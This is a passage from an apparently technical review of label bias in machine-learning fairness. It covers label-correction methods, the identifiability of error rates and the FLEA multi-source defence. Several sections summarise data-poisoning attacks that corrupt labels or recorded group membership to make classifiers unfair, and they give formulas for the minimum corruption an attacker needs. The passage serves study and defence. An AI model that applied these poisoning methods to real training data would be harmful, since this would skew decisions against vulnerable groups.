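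With a tolerance of 5%, each group's share in the example population must be within 5% of the overall 38%, or between 36.1% and 39.9%. Reaching that range takes 61 label flips in A and 4 in B. About 42 of the flips in A correct an error.

The test used records of bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. A positive label here means fraud, the undesirable outcome. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues flipped labels only for applicants aged 50 or over (group A), at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The table gives results at the 20% rate, calculated from their published error rates.

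| Injected errors in A | Method | Injected errors corrected | Correct labels of the same class spoiled in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate recorded as fraud (β = 20%) | Fair-OBNC | 43% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate recorded as fraud (β = 20%) | Massaging | 49% | 10.1% |
| Fraud recorded as legitimate (α = 20%) | Fair-OBNC | 3% | 6.4% |
| Fraud recorded as legitimate (α = 20%) | Massaging | 4% | 10.8% |

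When legitimate applications were mislabelled as fraud, massaging corrected half the errors in group A but added about as many in group B, so the share of correct labels went from about 90% to 89.9%. Fair-OBNC raised the share to 92.4%, but changed 24% of group A's correct fraud labels to legitimate. Plain OBNC relabelled about 27% of all records and left only 81% of labels correct.

When fraud was mislabelled as legitimate, neither method found much of it. Both reduced the gap largely by relabelling real fraud in group B as legitimate. Yet 99.8% of labels were correct after either method, because fraud is so rare that these errors barely change the overall percentage.

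Models trained on Fair-OBNC's labels had a demographic parity ratio (the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's) 150% higher on average than models trained on the noisy labels, but they caught slightly less fraud. With massaged labels, the ratio fell to zero. Massaging had given fraud labels to the most suspicious-looking applicants in B, so the model learned to give those applicants the highest scores, and everyone it predicted to be fraudulent was in B.

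The experiment suits these methods unusually well because the researchers shuffled the applicants' ages before adding errors. As a result, the groups had no true difference and no other feature could reveal a person's age. Each of these conditions is rare in real datasets.

Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, keep Fair-OBNC's rule for the number of flips but choose the labels by a different score:

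score = 0.2 × (1 − margin) + 0.6 × disagreement + 0.2 × ΔDP

- **Margin** is how far the model's predicted probability lies outside a middle band of uncertain values.
- **Disagreement** adds up the links between a record and those of its ten or so nearest neighbours that have the opposite label. Closer neighbours have stronger links. Before adding them up, the method strengthens links that are already strong compared with those around them and weakens the rest, a procedure borrowed from geometry called Ricci flow.
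- **ΔDP** is the demographic parity ratio after flipping this one label, minus the ratio before.

In the example population, the ratio starts at 30/40, or 0.75. Changing one negative label in A to positive makes it 30.1/40, so ΔDP is 0.0025. Changing one positive label in B to negative gives a ΔDP of about 0.0005. Every negative label in A has the same ΔDP, whether it is right or wrong, so ΔDP favours a group without helping to find the errors inside it. One flip also has less effect in a larger dataset, so in the fraud data, with a million records, ΔDP would hardly alter the ranking unless the program rescales it.

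Fair-OBNC starts with labels that the classifiers contradict with high confidence, whereas GFLC's margin term gives more weight to records that the model classifies with low confidence. The better choice depends on how the errors arose. If a prejudiced official marks everyone in one group down by a small amount, the outcome changes only for borderline candidates, and GFLC's term fits that case. Random flips also affect strong candidates, whose wrong labels are the easiest to recognise, so Fair-OBNC's order fits better there.

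Sulaiman and Roy injected errors into A in the same fraud data but did not report how many of them GFLC corrected. On clean test labels, GFLC's AUROC was 0.874, 0.843 and 0.799 at the three noise rates, compared with 0.813, 0.783 and 0.752 for Fair-OBNC. The comparison favours GFLC somewhat, because its results come from one chosen configuration and Fair-OBNC's are averages over 50 random ones. The comparison also includes no model trained on the uncorrected labels, so it does not show whether either method improved accuracy.

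### The order of the flips

Thandri and Pradhan's influence-based ranking removed most gaps with fewer than 5% of labels flipped. They compared it with four other ways of ordering the flips. Random flipping needed close to 50% of the labels to reach parity, by which point the labels carry almost no information and the groups' outcomes are equal because they are nearly random. Starting with the labels the model was least certain about did not reliably reduce the gap. Retraining after every candidate flip did reduce it, but was too slow for the larger datasets.

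The remaining order, expected utility, also considers whether the label is likely to be wrong. If p is the model's probability for the recorded label, the published formula simplifies to

(1 − p) × change in the fairness metric after the flip

This method multiplies the estimated chance that a label is wrong by the benefit of changing it. It narrowed the gap quickly on the German loan data and COMPAS, but it retrains the model for each candidate and was nearly as slow as plain retraining.

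Thandri and Pradhan injected no known errors, so they could not count how many they recovered. Accuracy at parity was between 4.8% and 44% lower, depending on the order of the flips. Continuing to flip labels beyond parity in the order given by the influence ranking produced a gap in the opposite direction.

### Reweighting instead of relabelling

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, weight the training records and leave the labels unchanged. They note that changing labels may legally count as training on falsified data. They derive the weights from a model of how a biased person assigns labels.

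They assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness measure, such as demographic parity. The biased labeller tries to be accurate but ends up with a certain amount of bias. Among all the ways of labelling with that much bias, the labeller's is the closest to the truth, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are). For demographic parity with one affected group, this means that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in the group. Weights can then reverse it:

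weight of a positive record in the group = e^λ / (1 + e^λ)

weight of a negative record in the group = 1 / (1 + e^λ)

Nobody knows λ in advance, so the method first trains a model with λ set to zero, which gives every record the same weight. If the model predicts positives less often for the group than for everyone, the method raises λ and trains again.

In group A, an e^λ of 2 makes each positive count twice as much as a negative. The model's scores rise from 0.675, 0.45 and 0.075 to 0.81, 0.62 and 0.14, which average 40%. They don't exactly match the true chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, because A's errors are random flips and not the kind that Jiang and Nachum assume. But the model accepts the middle row again, as it did with the simpler weights described earlier.

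Their main experiments used five standard datasets with no errors deliberately added. The table gives both results for logistic regression when the target was demographic parity, measured on the recorded test labels.

| Dataset | Error, no correction | Error, reweighted | Fairness violation, no correction | Fairness violation, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.035 | 0.006 |
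| German loans | 24.9% | 25.2% | 0.077 | 0.014 |
| Adult | 14.2% | 16.5% | 0.117 | 0.004 |
| COMPAS | 31.5% | 35.4% | 0.205 | 0.016 |
| Communities and crime | 11.6% | 30.1% | 0.421 | 0.011 |

The violations fall nearly to zero in every row, but the error rate on the crime data more than doubles. Either the recorded labels in that dataset were badly biased or the weights removed a real difference between communities, and testing on the recorded labels cannot show which.

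Jiang and Nachum injected known errors into the MNIST digits by changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". Accuracy on correct test labels was 97.9% after training on the true labels, 88.2% after training on the altered ones, and 96.2% when their method reweighted the altered training examples. Reweighting recovered about four-fifths of the lost accuracy. But the researchers had specified in the method that a tenth of the digits should be twos, and an analyst with real data seldom knows the right rate.

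### When the groups really differ

The main objection to all these methods is that narrowing the gap does not necessarily correct errors, since the groups' true rates may differ. Kamiran and Calders, who helped develop massaging, made this argument with Žliobaitė in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*. They describe an invented university that accepts 41% of men and 19% of women. Most women apply to medicine, which accepts fewer people than computer science does. Within each programme, the acceptance rate for women is 10 percentage points lower than for men.

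The researchers estimate a fair acceptance rate for each programme by averaging the men's and women's rates, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates the university would accept 36% of men and 24% of women overall, so the choice of programme explains 12 points of the 22-point gap and discrimination accounts for the other 10. Massaging would remove all 22 points, which would discriminate against men. The researchers' alternative, local massaging, changes labels separately within each programme and keeps the difference that programme choice explains. They leave it to the law or to experts in the field to decide which features count as legitimate explanations.

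The same problem arises in group A. Its recorded labels would look identical if they were all correct and only 30% of the group were qualified, so nobody can tell from the data alone which case is true. The table compares the two cases.

| Method | Labels changed | Wrong labels afterwards, if 100 in A were wrong | Wrong labels afterwards, if none were wrong | A's true positive rate after retraining, if 100 were wrong |
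|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56% |
| Massaging | 80 in A, 80 in B | about 150 | 160 | 56% |
| Fair-OBNC, 5% tolerance | 61 in A, 4 in B | 81 | 65 | 56% |
| FairLabel, stopping at parity | 100 in A | 77 | 100 | 86% |
| FairLabel, without stopping | 191 in A | 119 | 191 | 86% |
| Jiang and Nachum's weights | 0 | 100 | 0 | 86% |

Massaging and Fair-OBNC leave the true positive rate at 56% because the only labels they flip in A belong to people at 0.9, whom the model accepts anyway. The weights don't change any labels, but they do harm if the recorded labels were right, because the model would still accept the middle row of A, where only 45% of people would then be qualified.

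Defenders reply that parity is a reasonable starting assumption when people already know the labels are discriminatory. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a survey in which different interviewers visit different hospitals and ask whether patients are anxious. If one city's patients seem far more anxious, the difference more likely comes from the interviewers than from the cities. For group A, similar outside evidence might be a court finding that the lender had turned away qualified people from A. A true rate of 40% would then be a better guess than 30%, even though nobody could say which 100 rejections were wrong.

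How strong that evidence must be depends on the method. Suppose e of A's negative labels are wrong, and a perfect ranking puts those labels first. Raising A to parity takes 100 flips, which correct all e errors and add 100 − e new ones. The dataset ends up with fewer wrong labels only if e is above 50, meaning that bias accounts for more than half of the recorded gap. With a realistic ranking, the share must be higher. Massaging cannot reduce the number of wrong labels in this population, even with a perfect ranking and all 100 errors present, because each of the 80 labels it changes in B was correct.

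## Attackers who corrupt data to make a model unfair

The methods in the previous section change labels to make the groups' outcomes more equal, but an attacker can change labels to do the opposite. Researchers call this poisoning, a term that covers any deliberate corruption of training data.

Many of a careless labeller's mistakes fall on records that make no difference to the model's decisions, but an attacker can choose the records that matter. Suppose every label in the example population starts out correct. Random errors in group A change no decisions until α passes about 17%, or 67 wrong labels. An attacker could cause the same change in decisions with 21 wrong labels, or 0.4% of the dataset, if they all belonged to people with a true chance of 0.6. Either way, A's true positive rate falls from 86% to 56%, but overall accuracy barely changes, so an organisation that monitored only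 accuracy would probably not notice.

Attackers can change the recorded group instead of the labels, for example by listing some women as men. The labels are still correct, so a method that searches for implausible labels won't detect the change. Training that ignores the group is unaffected, but fairness constraints and audits rely on the recorded group. Attackers can also add new records without changing existing ones, which may be easier if the data come from a public source.

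### Early attacks on fairness

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, adapted a type of attack originally meant to make models inaccurate. Their attacker adds training records so that the model gives fewer positive predictions to a disadvantaged group and more to an advantaged one. They suggest that the attacker could be the developer of a tool for predicting reoffending, or a few ill-intentioned people answering an online survey. The same attacks can be used to estimate the worst that honest labelling mistakes could do.

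They tested two attackers on synthetic data and on COMPAS. One knew the model and its training data, while the other had only similar data and had to plan the attack on a substitute model. Both widened the demographic parity gap but had a more modest effect on accuracy. The less informed attacker was less reliable. Once the poisoned records passed about 20%, accuracy on COMPAS sometimes fell sharply, which a developer could easily notice. Attacks planned against logistic regression also worked on support vector machines and naive Bayes (a simple model that treats each feature as separate evidence), but they had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

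In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) consider other motives, such as profiting from biased credit decisions or discrediting a government agency by making its model look unfair. The researchers attacked models trained on German loan data, COMPAS and a survey of drug use, with gender as the group. They added up to one poisoned record for every genuine one.

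Their most effective attack uses influence functions, which other researchers use to find harmful labels. It widened the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps more than the attack by Solans and colleagues did, and the attacker could adjust how much it also reduced accuracy. An older attack designed only to reduce accuracy was very effective at doing so but had little effect on fairness. A defence that works against accuracy attacks may therefore be untested against attacks on fairness.

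### Attacks on fair classifiers

In *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022) studied how little data corruption is needed to defeat a fairness constraint.

Their attacker wants the developer to end up with the unfair model that training would produce without a constraint. That model has the lowest training error, so constrained training will choose it if it looks fair on the recorded data. Changing some people's recorded group can make it look fair without affecting its training error. Jo and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the smallest share of records an attacker must change is

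Δ × m / max(TPR, FNR)

Here TPR is the overall true positive rate, and FNR is 1 − TPR. Δ is the larger of the two differences between a group's true positive rate and TPR, and m is the share of all records that are positives from the group with fewer positives. Because m is small when a group is small, attacks on small groups need fewer changes.

In the example population, an equal opportunity constraint repaired the model trained on biased labels, raising A's true positive rate from 56% to 86%. By this formula, an attacker could undo this repair by changing the recorded group of 93 of the 5,000 people (1.9%). The unfair model would then appear to find about 82% of the recorded positives in both groups, while still finding only 56% of A's qualified people.

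The researchers tested the attack on 6,000 synthetic records, changing the recorded group in 3.2% of the training data. They attacked an ordinary fairness constraint and two methods built to withstand corrupted data, Err-Tol and FR-Train. Err-Tol loosens its constraint to allow for a known amount of corruption, and FR-Train uses a trusted sample. The gap in the table is Δ, so the difference between the two groups can be up to twice Δ.

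| Training data | Constraint, accuracy | Constraint, gap | Err-Tol, accuracy | Err-Tol, gap | FR-Train, accuracy | FR-Train, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Random labels flipped | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Random groups changed | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Chosen groups changed | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

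Logistic regression with no constraint had an accuracy of 0.88 and a gap of 0.19, and the attack brought Err-Tol to the same figures. Accuracy rose in all three cases because the constraint had lowered it and the attack removed much of the constraint's effect, so a developer watching accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

Carefully choosing which records to change did clearly more harm than random changes to the ordinary constraint and to FR-Train. Err-Tol did almost as badly with random changes, probably because its looser constraint already allowed the unfair model. The trusted sample helped FR-Train, but its gap still more than doubled. All these results come from one synthetic dataset, in which the researchers deliberately linked the label to the group.

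### Large attacks on four kinds of model

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, designed an attack meant to work on any kind of classifier. They tested it on the German loan (800 training records), drug use (1,500) and COMPAS (5,771) data, again using gender as the group. The table shows how accuracy and the equalized odds gap (the larger of its two differences) changed, in percentage points, when they added one poisoned record for every genuine one.

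| Model | German, accuracy | German, gap | Drug use, accuracy | Drug use, gap | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.0 | +45.3 | −40.5 | +82.5 | −41.9 | +77.5 |
| Logistic regression | −23.5 | +82.8 | −24.4 | +83.4 | −28.1 | +77.0 |
| Decision tree | −21.5 | +76.5 | −20.5 | +72.9 | −30.6 | +77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | −18.5 | +32.4 | −24.9 | +74.9 | −4.4 | +15.9 |

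In four of the twelve cases, the gap reached its maximum of 100 points. In all twelve, half the training data was poisoned, and accuracy fell by more than 18 points in every case but one. Few developers would release a model that had lost that much accuracy. These results differ from the paper's abstract, which describes adding "a small fraction" of poisoned records while preserving performance. In the paper's plots of smaller attacks, the gap was still generally wider than under earlier attacks.

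Some of the accuracy figures are also odd. Logistic regression usually gets about two-thirds of COMPAS cases right, and a model that followed gender alone would get about 51% right. A 42-point fall from a typical starting accuracy would leave naive Bayes at around 25%, so either the data were unusually easy to predict before the attack or the figure is wrong.

With as many poisoned records as the new attack, one of the older attacks, by Mehrabi and colleagues, widened the gap for logistic regression on COMPAS by 66.5 points and lowered accuracy by 13.4 points. The new attack added about 10 points to the gap and lowered accuracy by twice as much. Its main advantage was on decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, which the older attacks affected much less. All four models had gender as an input, and none had a fairness constraint.

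### Comparing data sources

Many organisations collect training data from several places, such as hospitals, bank branches or data vendors. An attacker may be able to corrupt only some of these sources. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) presents a defence that relies on this limit. It compares the sources with one another, removes the ones that look suspicious and merges the rest. The developer can then train any model on the merged data, with or without a fairness constraint.

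FLEA compares each pair of sources in three ways:

- Discrepancy is the largest difference in error rate that any classifier could have between the two sources.
- Disparity is the largest difference in demographic parity gap that any classifier could have between them.
- Disbalance is the difference between the sources in the share of records that belong to a given group.

For discrepancy and disparity, "any classifier" means any in a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers. Checking every one is impractical, so FLEA trains a classifier to make the difference as large as possible. For discrepancy, it reverses all the labels in one source and trains on both sources together. A classifier that does well on this combined data is accurate on one source's original labels and inaccurate on the other's. For disparity, it trains a classifier to favour one group in the first source and the other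 group in the second.

Suppose that the 5,000 people in the example population applied at five bank branches, each with 200 applicants from A and 800 from B, and that two of the branches produced all 100 wrong labels, 50 each. The discrepancy between an honest branch and a biased one is 5 points, because a classifier that accepts everyone makes 50 more errors per 1,000 people on the biased records. Disparity and disbalance are zero, apart from chance, because neither uses the labels.

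### The filter

FLEA adds the three measures to get one score for each pair of sources. The table shows these scores, in points, for the five branches, assuming that chance adds 2 points to every comparison between different branches. Branches 4 and 5 are biased.

| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Branch 4 | Branch 5 | Third-lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
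| Branch 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Branch 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Branch 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Branch 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

With five sources, FLEA takes each source's third-lowest score, counting the zero for its comparison with itself, and keeps the three sources for which this number is lowest. A branch must resemble two others for its third-lowest score to be low. The two biased branches resemble only each other, so FLEA removes both. A model trained on the remaining three would again find 86% of A's qualified people.

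If three branches had the same bias, FLEA would keep those three and remove the two honest ones. This is why it needs more than half of the sources to be honest.

The filter keeps just over half of the sources even when none of them is faulty. In the example, that means losing 2,000 records, including 400 from group A. Losing those 400 matters because group A has few records to begin with.

### The guarantee

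Iofinova and colleagues prove that FLEA works against any attacker, given enough data, if more than half of the sources are honest samples from the same population. For every classifier in the family, the error rate and demographic parity gap measured on the records FLEA keeps are close to their true values. The possible difference from the true values shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records per source, so halving it takes about four times as many records. A corrupted source may pass the filter, but only if it is similar enough to the honest ones to have little effect on these two measurements.

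The five branches may be too small for this. The share of qualified people alone would typically differ by about 2 points between two honest branches of 1,000 people, and the largest difference over a whole family of classifiers would be greater, so a discrepancy of 5 points might not stand out. Flips in a small group are especially hard to detect because discrepancy is calculated over everyone. A biased branch that wrongly labels 50 of its 80 qualified applicants from A still has only 5% of its labels wrong.

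The proof also covers only demographic parity, not equal opportunity or equalized odds. The researchers expect similar filters to be possible for those measures but say the analysis could be harder.

Honest sources also differ in practice. The researchers prove a second version of the theorem that lets each honest source differ from the target population by up to η, meaning that the probability of any kind of record differs by at most that much. The possible error then includes a part proportional to η, which more data cannot remove. The theorem requires η to be below one eighteenth of the smaller group's share of the population, a limit of 1.1% for group A.

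### Experimental results

In the main experiments, the researchers split each of four datasets into five equal sources and corrupted two of the five. They tried eleven manipulations, including flipping every label in a source, changing everyone's recorded gender, replacing a source's records with misleading ones and, as a check, changing nothing. The models were logistic regressions with a penalty for unfairness. The table gives the worst accuracy and the widest demographic parity gap across the eleven.

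| Dataset | No filter, accuracy | No filter, gap | FLEA, accuracy | FLEA, gap | Honest sources only, accuracy | Honest sources only, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 66.2% | 22.4 points | 70.2% | 2.1 points | 70.3% | 1.8 points |
| COMPAS | 63.1% | 21.1 points | 65.9% | 5.5 points | 66.2% | 3.8 points |
| Drug use | 60.0% | 27.7 points | 64.3% | 7.4 points | 64.4% | 6.4 points |
| German loans | 58.0% | 21.3 points | 65.9% | 6.6 points | 67.3% | 5.6 points |

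FLEA's results were close to those of a developer who knew which sources were honest. The simplest alternative, training one model per source and taking a majority vote, was less consistent. It cut the gap to 9.1 points on Adult but widened it to 37.7 points on the German loans.

The Adult and German models are not very useful, however. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would be more accurate than any model in the table and would have no demographic parity gap. The same is true of predicting that everyone is a good risk in the German data, where 70% of applicants are. The results on these two datasets are therefore evidence that the filter works, but they don't show that it leads to good models.

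A larger test used census data from 51 state-level sources, with up to 10,000 people each.

| Corrupted sources | No filter, accuracy | No filter, gap | FLEA, accuracy | FLEA, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.4% | 6.6 points | 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 73.7% | 13.0 points | 75.4% | 0.5 points |
| 15 | 72.9% | 19.9 points | 75.4% | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 71.2% | 26.6 points | 75.3% | 0.6 points |
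| 25 | 58.2% | 26.1 points | 74.0% | 5.8 points |

FLEA did slightly worse with 25 corrupted sources, when only 26 honest ones remained. The formal guarantee probably does not apply to this test, because it requires η to be below about 2.7%. A single state whose share of residents born abroad differed from the target population's by 3 points would break that condition. The filter therefore seems to tolerate larger differences between honest sources than the theorem allows.

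The researchers also tested which of the three measures FLEA needs. With 20 corrupted states, removing disparity widened the worst gap from 0.5 points to 4.4, and removing discrepancy lowered the worst accuracy from 75.3% to 69.9%. Removing disbalance, which is there mainly to make the proof work, made almost no difference.

Most of these manipulations were crude. The one closest to label bias replaced every label in a source with the person's group, which makes α 100% in one group and β 100% in the other. None flipped a moderate share of one group's positive labels, as the two biased branches did, so the experiments do not show whether FLEA would detect such flips.

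### A single dataset and its sources

FLEA cannot protect a single dataset because it has no other dataset to compare it with. Splitting the data at random would not help, because each part would contain about the same share of corrupted records and the parts would look alike. Earlier theoretical work shows that no method can fully protect a single dataset against malicious changes. The same limit applies to several sources merged without a record of which data came from which source.

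A data owner who wants to use FLEA therefore needs to record the source of each label, such as an annotator, clinic, branch or vendor. If several people labelled the same record, the owner should keep each person's answer as well as the majority vote. Recording who entered the group listed in each record is also useful, since attackers can change that too. A log of later edits is useful because someone with access to the merged database could corrupt records from every source at once.

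The sources also have to be comparable. If annotators receive records at random, large differences between their datasets probably come from how they label. Clinics are harder to compare because they treat different patients. A clinic that treats mostly members of group A would have a high disbalance with the other clinics, and FLEA might remove its data, which could be much of the data about group A.

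If each annotator is treated as a source, some may have labelled too few records for a reliable comparison, and FLEA becomes slow with thousands of sources because it has to train two classifiers for every pair. Grouping annotators by employer or vendor would help with both problems. It would also make the filter harder to defeat, because an attacker can open hundreds of online accounts more easily than they can control most of the vendors.

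Even with good records, FLEA is better suited to handling attacks than common prejudices. An attacker may control only a few sources, but a prejudice can affect most of the people who label the data. In that case, FLEA would treat the prejudiced labels as normal and could remove the sources that labelled people fairly.

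## How small a corruption can be found

Wrong labels are harder to find when they are rarer, even if the detection method's error rates stay the same. In the example population, which has 100 wrong labels, a method that flags 90% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones has a precision of 27%. If only 20 labels were wrong, it would flag 18 wrong labels and 249 correct ones, and its precision would drop to 7%. For at least half of its flags to be right in that case, it could flag no more than 0.36% of the correct labels.

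Searching fewer labels helps:

| Labels searched | Flagged, 100 wrong | Precision | Flagged, 20 wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 335 | 27% | 267 | 7% |
| Group A's | 135 | 67% | 67 | 27% |
| Group A's negative labels | 120 | 75% | 48 | 38% |

But to search this way, an analyst must already suspect which group has the errors and in which direction. Searching only group A also cannot show whether its labels are worse than group B's.

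### Group rates and chance

An auditor who only wants to know whether A's labels are biased could compare the groups' shares of positives instead of checking individual labels. The 100 flips lower A's share from 40% to 30%, which is far too large a drop to be chance. Twenty flips lower it to 38%, and that 2-point shortfall could easily be chance, because a true share of 40% has a standard error of about 1.55 points in a random sample of 1,000 people. B's share varies too, which brings the standard error of the gap between the groups to 1.7 points. The gap would reach the usual 5% significance level at about 3.4 points, or 34 flips.

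At the same flip rate, the 2-point gap would become significant with about 14,400 people instead of 5,000. But the auditor still wouldn't know whether wrong labels or a real difference between the groups caused it.

### Several explanations for the same data

Suppose the dataset is so large that chance no longer matters. With α at 25%, the dataset records 67.5%, 45% and 7.5% of A's three kinds of people as qualified. If the flips are random among qualified people and β is zero, each true chance is the recorded share divided by 1 − α. Many values of α fit:

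| α in group A | True chances of being qualified | Share of A truly qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675, 0.45, 0.075 | 30% |
| 25% | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 40% |
| 32.5% | 1, 0.67, 0.11 | 44% |

All three rows, and every α between them, produce identical records, which statisticians call an identification problem. With 20 flips instead of 100, the data fit any α from 0 to 14.5%.

Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, give a more general example. They mix some of the negatives' features into the description of a typical positive, then adjust the error rates so that the recorded data stay the same. They work through the calculation only for the recorded negatives. For the recorded positives, the method works only if some of them are truly negative, so it would not work in group A, where β is zero. A's flip rate is instead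 uncertain because nobody in the group is certain to be qualified.

### Assumptions that settle the question

An extra assumption can single out one explanation, and Blum and Stangl assume that the groups have equal base rates. If 40% of B are qualified, 40% of A must be too, and α is 1 − 30/40, or 25%. With 20 flips, the same calculation gives 5%, but the standard error in a population of 5,000 is about 4 points, so the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. Jiang and Nachum also say that the true labels are difficult to recover without an assumption about how the biased ones arose.

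Another common assumption is that the data contain anchor points, which are records whose true class is certain. If some people in A were certainly qualified, the share of them recorded as unqualified would be α. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) describes this as the most common approach, but warns that it requires estimating the probability of a recorded label at a single point, which takes a great deal of data. With ten features, n records and a standard smoothness condition, the best possible error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/12), so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many records.

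Anchor points that are not quite certain distort the estimate of α most when corruption is small. An analyst who treated A's strongest candidates as certain, when their true chance is 0.9, would estimate α at 32.5% instead of 25%. With 20 flips, the estimate would be 14.5% instead of 5%, and with no flips, it would be 10% instead of 0%.

Zhang, Tian and Li instead assume that the true labels follow a logistic regression. The true chance of a positive label then approaches 1 for the strongest applicants, while the recorded chance levels off at 1 − α, where α is the flip rate, so the flip rate can be read from the plateau. They prove that this identifies the error rates if no feature is a linear combination of the others. The method would give the wrong flip rate if the true chance also levelled off below 1, as it would if even the best applicants sometimes defaulted.

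*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that one annotator's labels are generally not enough to separate the annotator's errors from the true share of positives. Two annotators are enough if the analyst can split the records into two groups with different true shares of positives, for example by a model's score. In each group, the analyst measures how often each annotator says yes and how often both say yes to the same record. That gives six measurements for six unknowns: α and β for each annotator, and the true share of positives in each group. With three or more annotators, the split is unnecessary.

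In the simplest case, β is zero, so everyone the first annotator calls qualified is qualified, and the share of them whom the second annotator rejects is the second annotator's α. The method works only if the annotators' errors are independent given the true label. If two loan officers share a prejudice and reject the same 100 qualified people in A, they never disagree, and the method estimates α as zero. Hanada and Futami also assume that an annotator's error rates do not vary with the score. They designed the method to check calibration in a single population, so an analyst looking for label bias would have to apply it to each demographic group separately.

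### How much bias would change the conclusion

An analyst who trusts none of these assumptions can still ask how much label bias it would take to change a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, do this for COMPAS, where the positive class is people who reoffended but the recorded label is rearrest. For simplicity, they assume that nobody is arrested falsely, that Black defendants' arrest records are accurate, and that a share h of white defendants reoffended without being rearrested.

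Let FP be the share of white defendants whom the tool rated high risk but the police did not rearrest, and N the share whom the police did not rearrest. The true false positive rate then lies between

(FP − h) / (N − h) and FP / (N − h)

The lower limit applies if the tool rated all the hidden reoffenders high risk, and the upper limit if it rated them all low risk. Both extremes are consistent with the recorded data.

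The tool's recorded false positive rate for white defendants was 23%, and it missed 48% of the white defendants who were rearrested. If h were 12 points, white and Black defendants would reoffend equally often. The true false positive rate for white defendants could then be anywhere from 4% to 29%, and the tool could have missed anywhere from 37% to 60% of white reoffenders. Fogliato and colleagues find that for most values in these ranges, the groups' error rates would differ by more than the recorded rates do. This contradicts a popular argument that the tool's unequal error rates merely reflect unequal rates of reoffending.

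### Limits against an attacker

An attacker can create this kind of ambiguity on purpose. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study an attacker who controls a random share c of the records and can replace them with anything, including false features and group memberships. They prove that for any training method, there are problems in which this attacker has at least an even chance of widening the demographic parity gap, compared with the best available model, by

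c / (2 × r × (1 − r) × (1 − c))

where r is the smaller group's share of the population. For the equal opportunity gap, the corresponding amount is

c / (2 × q × (1 − c))

where q is the share of all records that are true positives from the group with fewer of them. Neither increase can exceed 100 points. The table applies the formulas to a population of 5,000 in which 40% of each group is qualified.

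| Group A's share of the population | Parity gap, 20 records corrupted | Parity gap, 100 corrupted | Opportunity gap, 20 corrupted | Opportunity gap, 100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 points | 6.4 points | 2.5 points | 12.8 points |
| 5% | 4.2 points | 21 points | 10 points | 51 points |
| 2% | 10 points | 52 points | 25 points | 100 points |

The attacker's records are a share of the whole dataset, so they can distort a larger part of a small group.

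The proof for demographic parity uses two possible worlds that differ only in two rare kinds of people. In the first world, people of kind 1 are qualified members of A and people of kind 2 are unqualified members of B. In the second world, the two kinds are swapped. Each of the two available models is perfect in one world and wrong about both kinds of people in the other. In either world, the attacker adds records that look as if they came from the other one, in equal numbers. The two corrupted datasets have exactly the same distribution, so any training method chooses the wrong model at least half the time in one of the worlds. More data would not help, and neither would a method for detecting false records, since the records that are false in one world are genuine in the other.

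Checking accuracy may not reveal the corruption either. In a second construction, the attacker leaves the model as accurate as possible but widens the demographic parity gap by c / (2r), which is 5 percentage points if 100 records are corrupted and A is a fifth of the population.

Konstantinov and Lampert constructed these worst cases for their proofs, and an attacker who can change only labels is weaker. But they also describe training methods that, given enough data, keep the damage within a constant multiple of these limits against any such attacker. The limits apply to a single dataset of unknown quality. FLEA avoids them by comparing several sources, most of which must be uncorrupted.

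### Which fairness measures are most fragile

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) considers the same attacker but lets the model make some of its decisions at random. It examines how much accuracy a developer loses by enforcing a fairness measure on the corrupted data.

| Measure enforced | Accuracy loss grows in proportion to |
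|---|---|
| Demographic parity | c |
| Calibration, if the developer can regroup the scores after the attack | at most c |
| Equal opportunity | √c |
| Equalized odds | a constant, however small c is |
| Predictive parity | a constant, however small c is |

If c is 0.4%, √c is 6.3%, so the difference between the first and third rows is large, though the true losses also depend on multipliers the table leaves out.

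Demographic parity does well because restoring it requires changing few decisions. If A is 2% of the population and c is 2%, the attacker can shift the apparent share of A that the model accepts by up to 50 points. The developer can cancel this shift by randomising about half of the decisions about A, or only 1% of all decisions.

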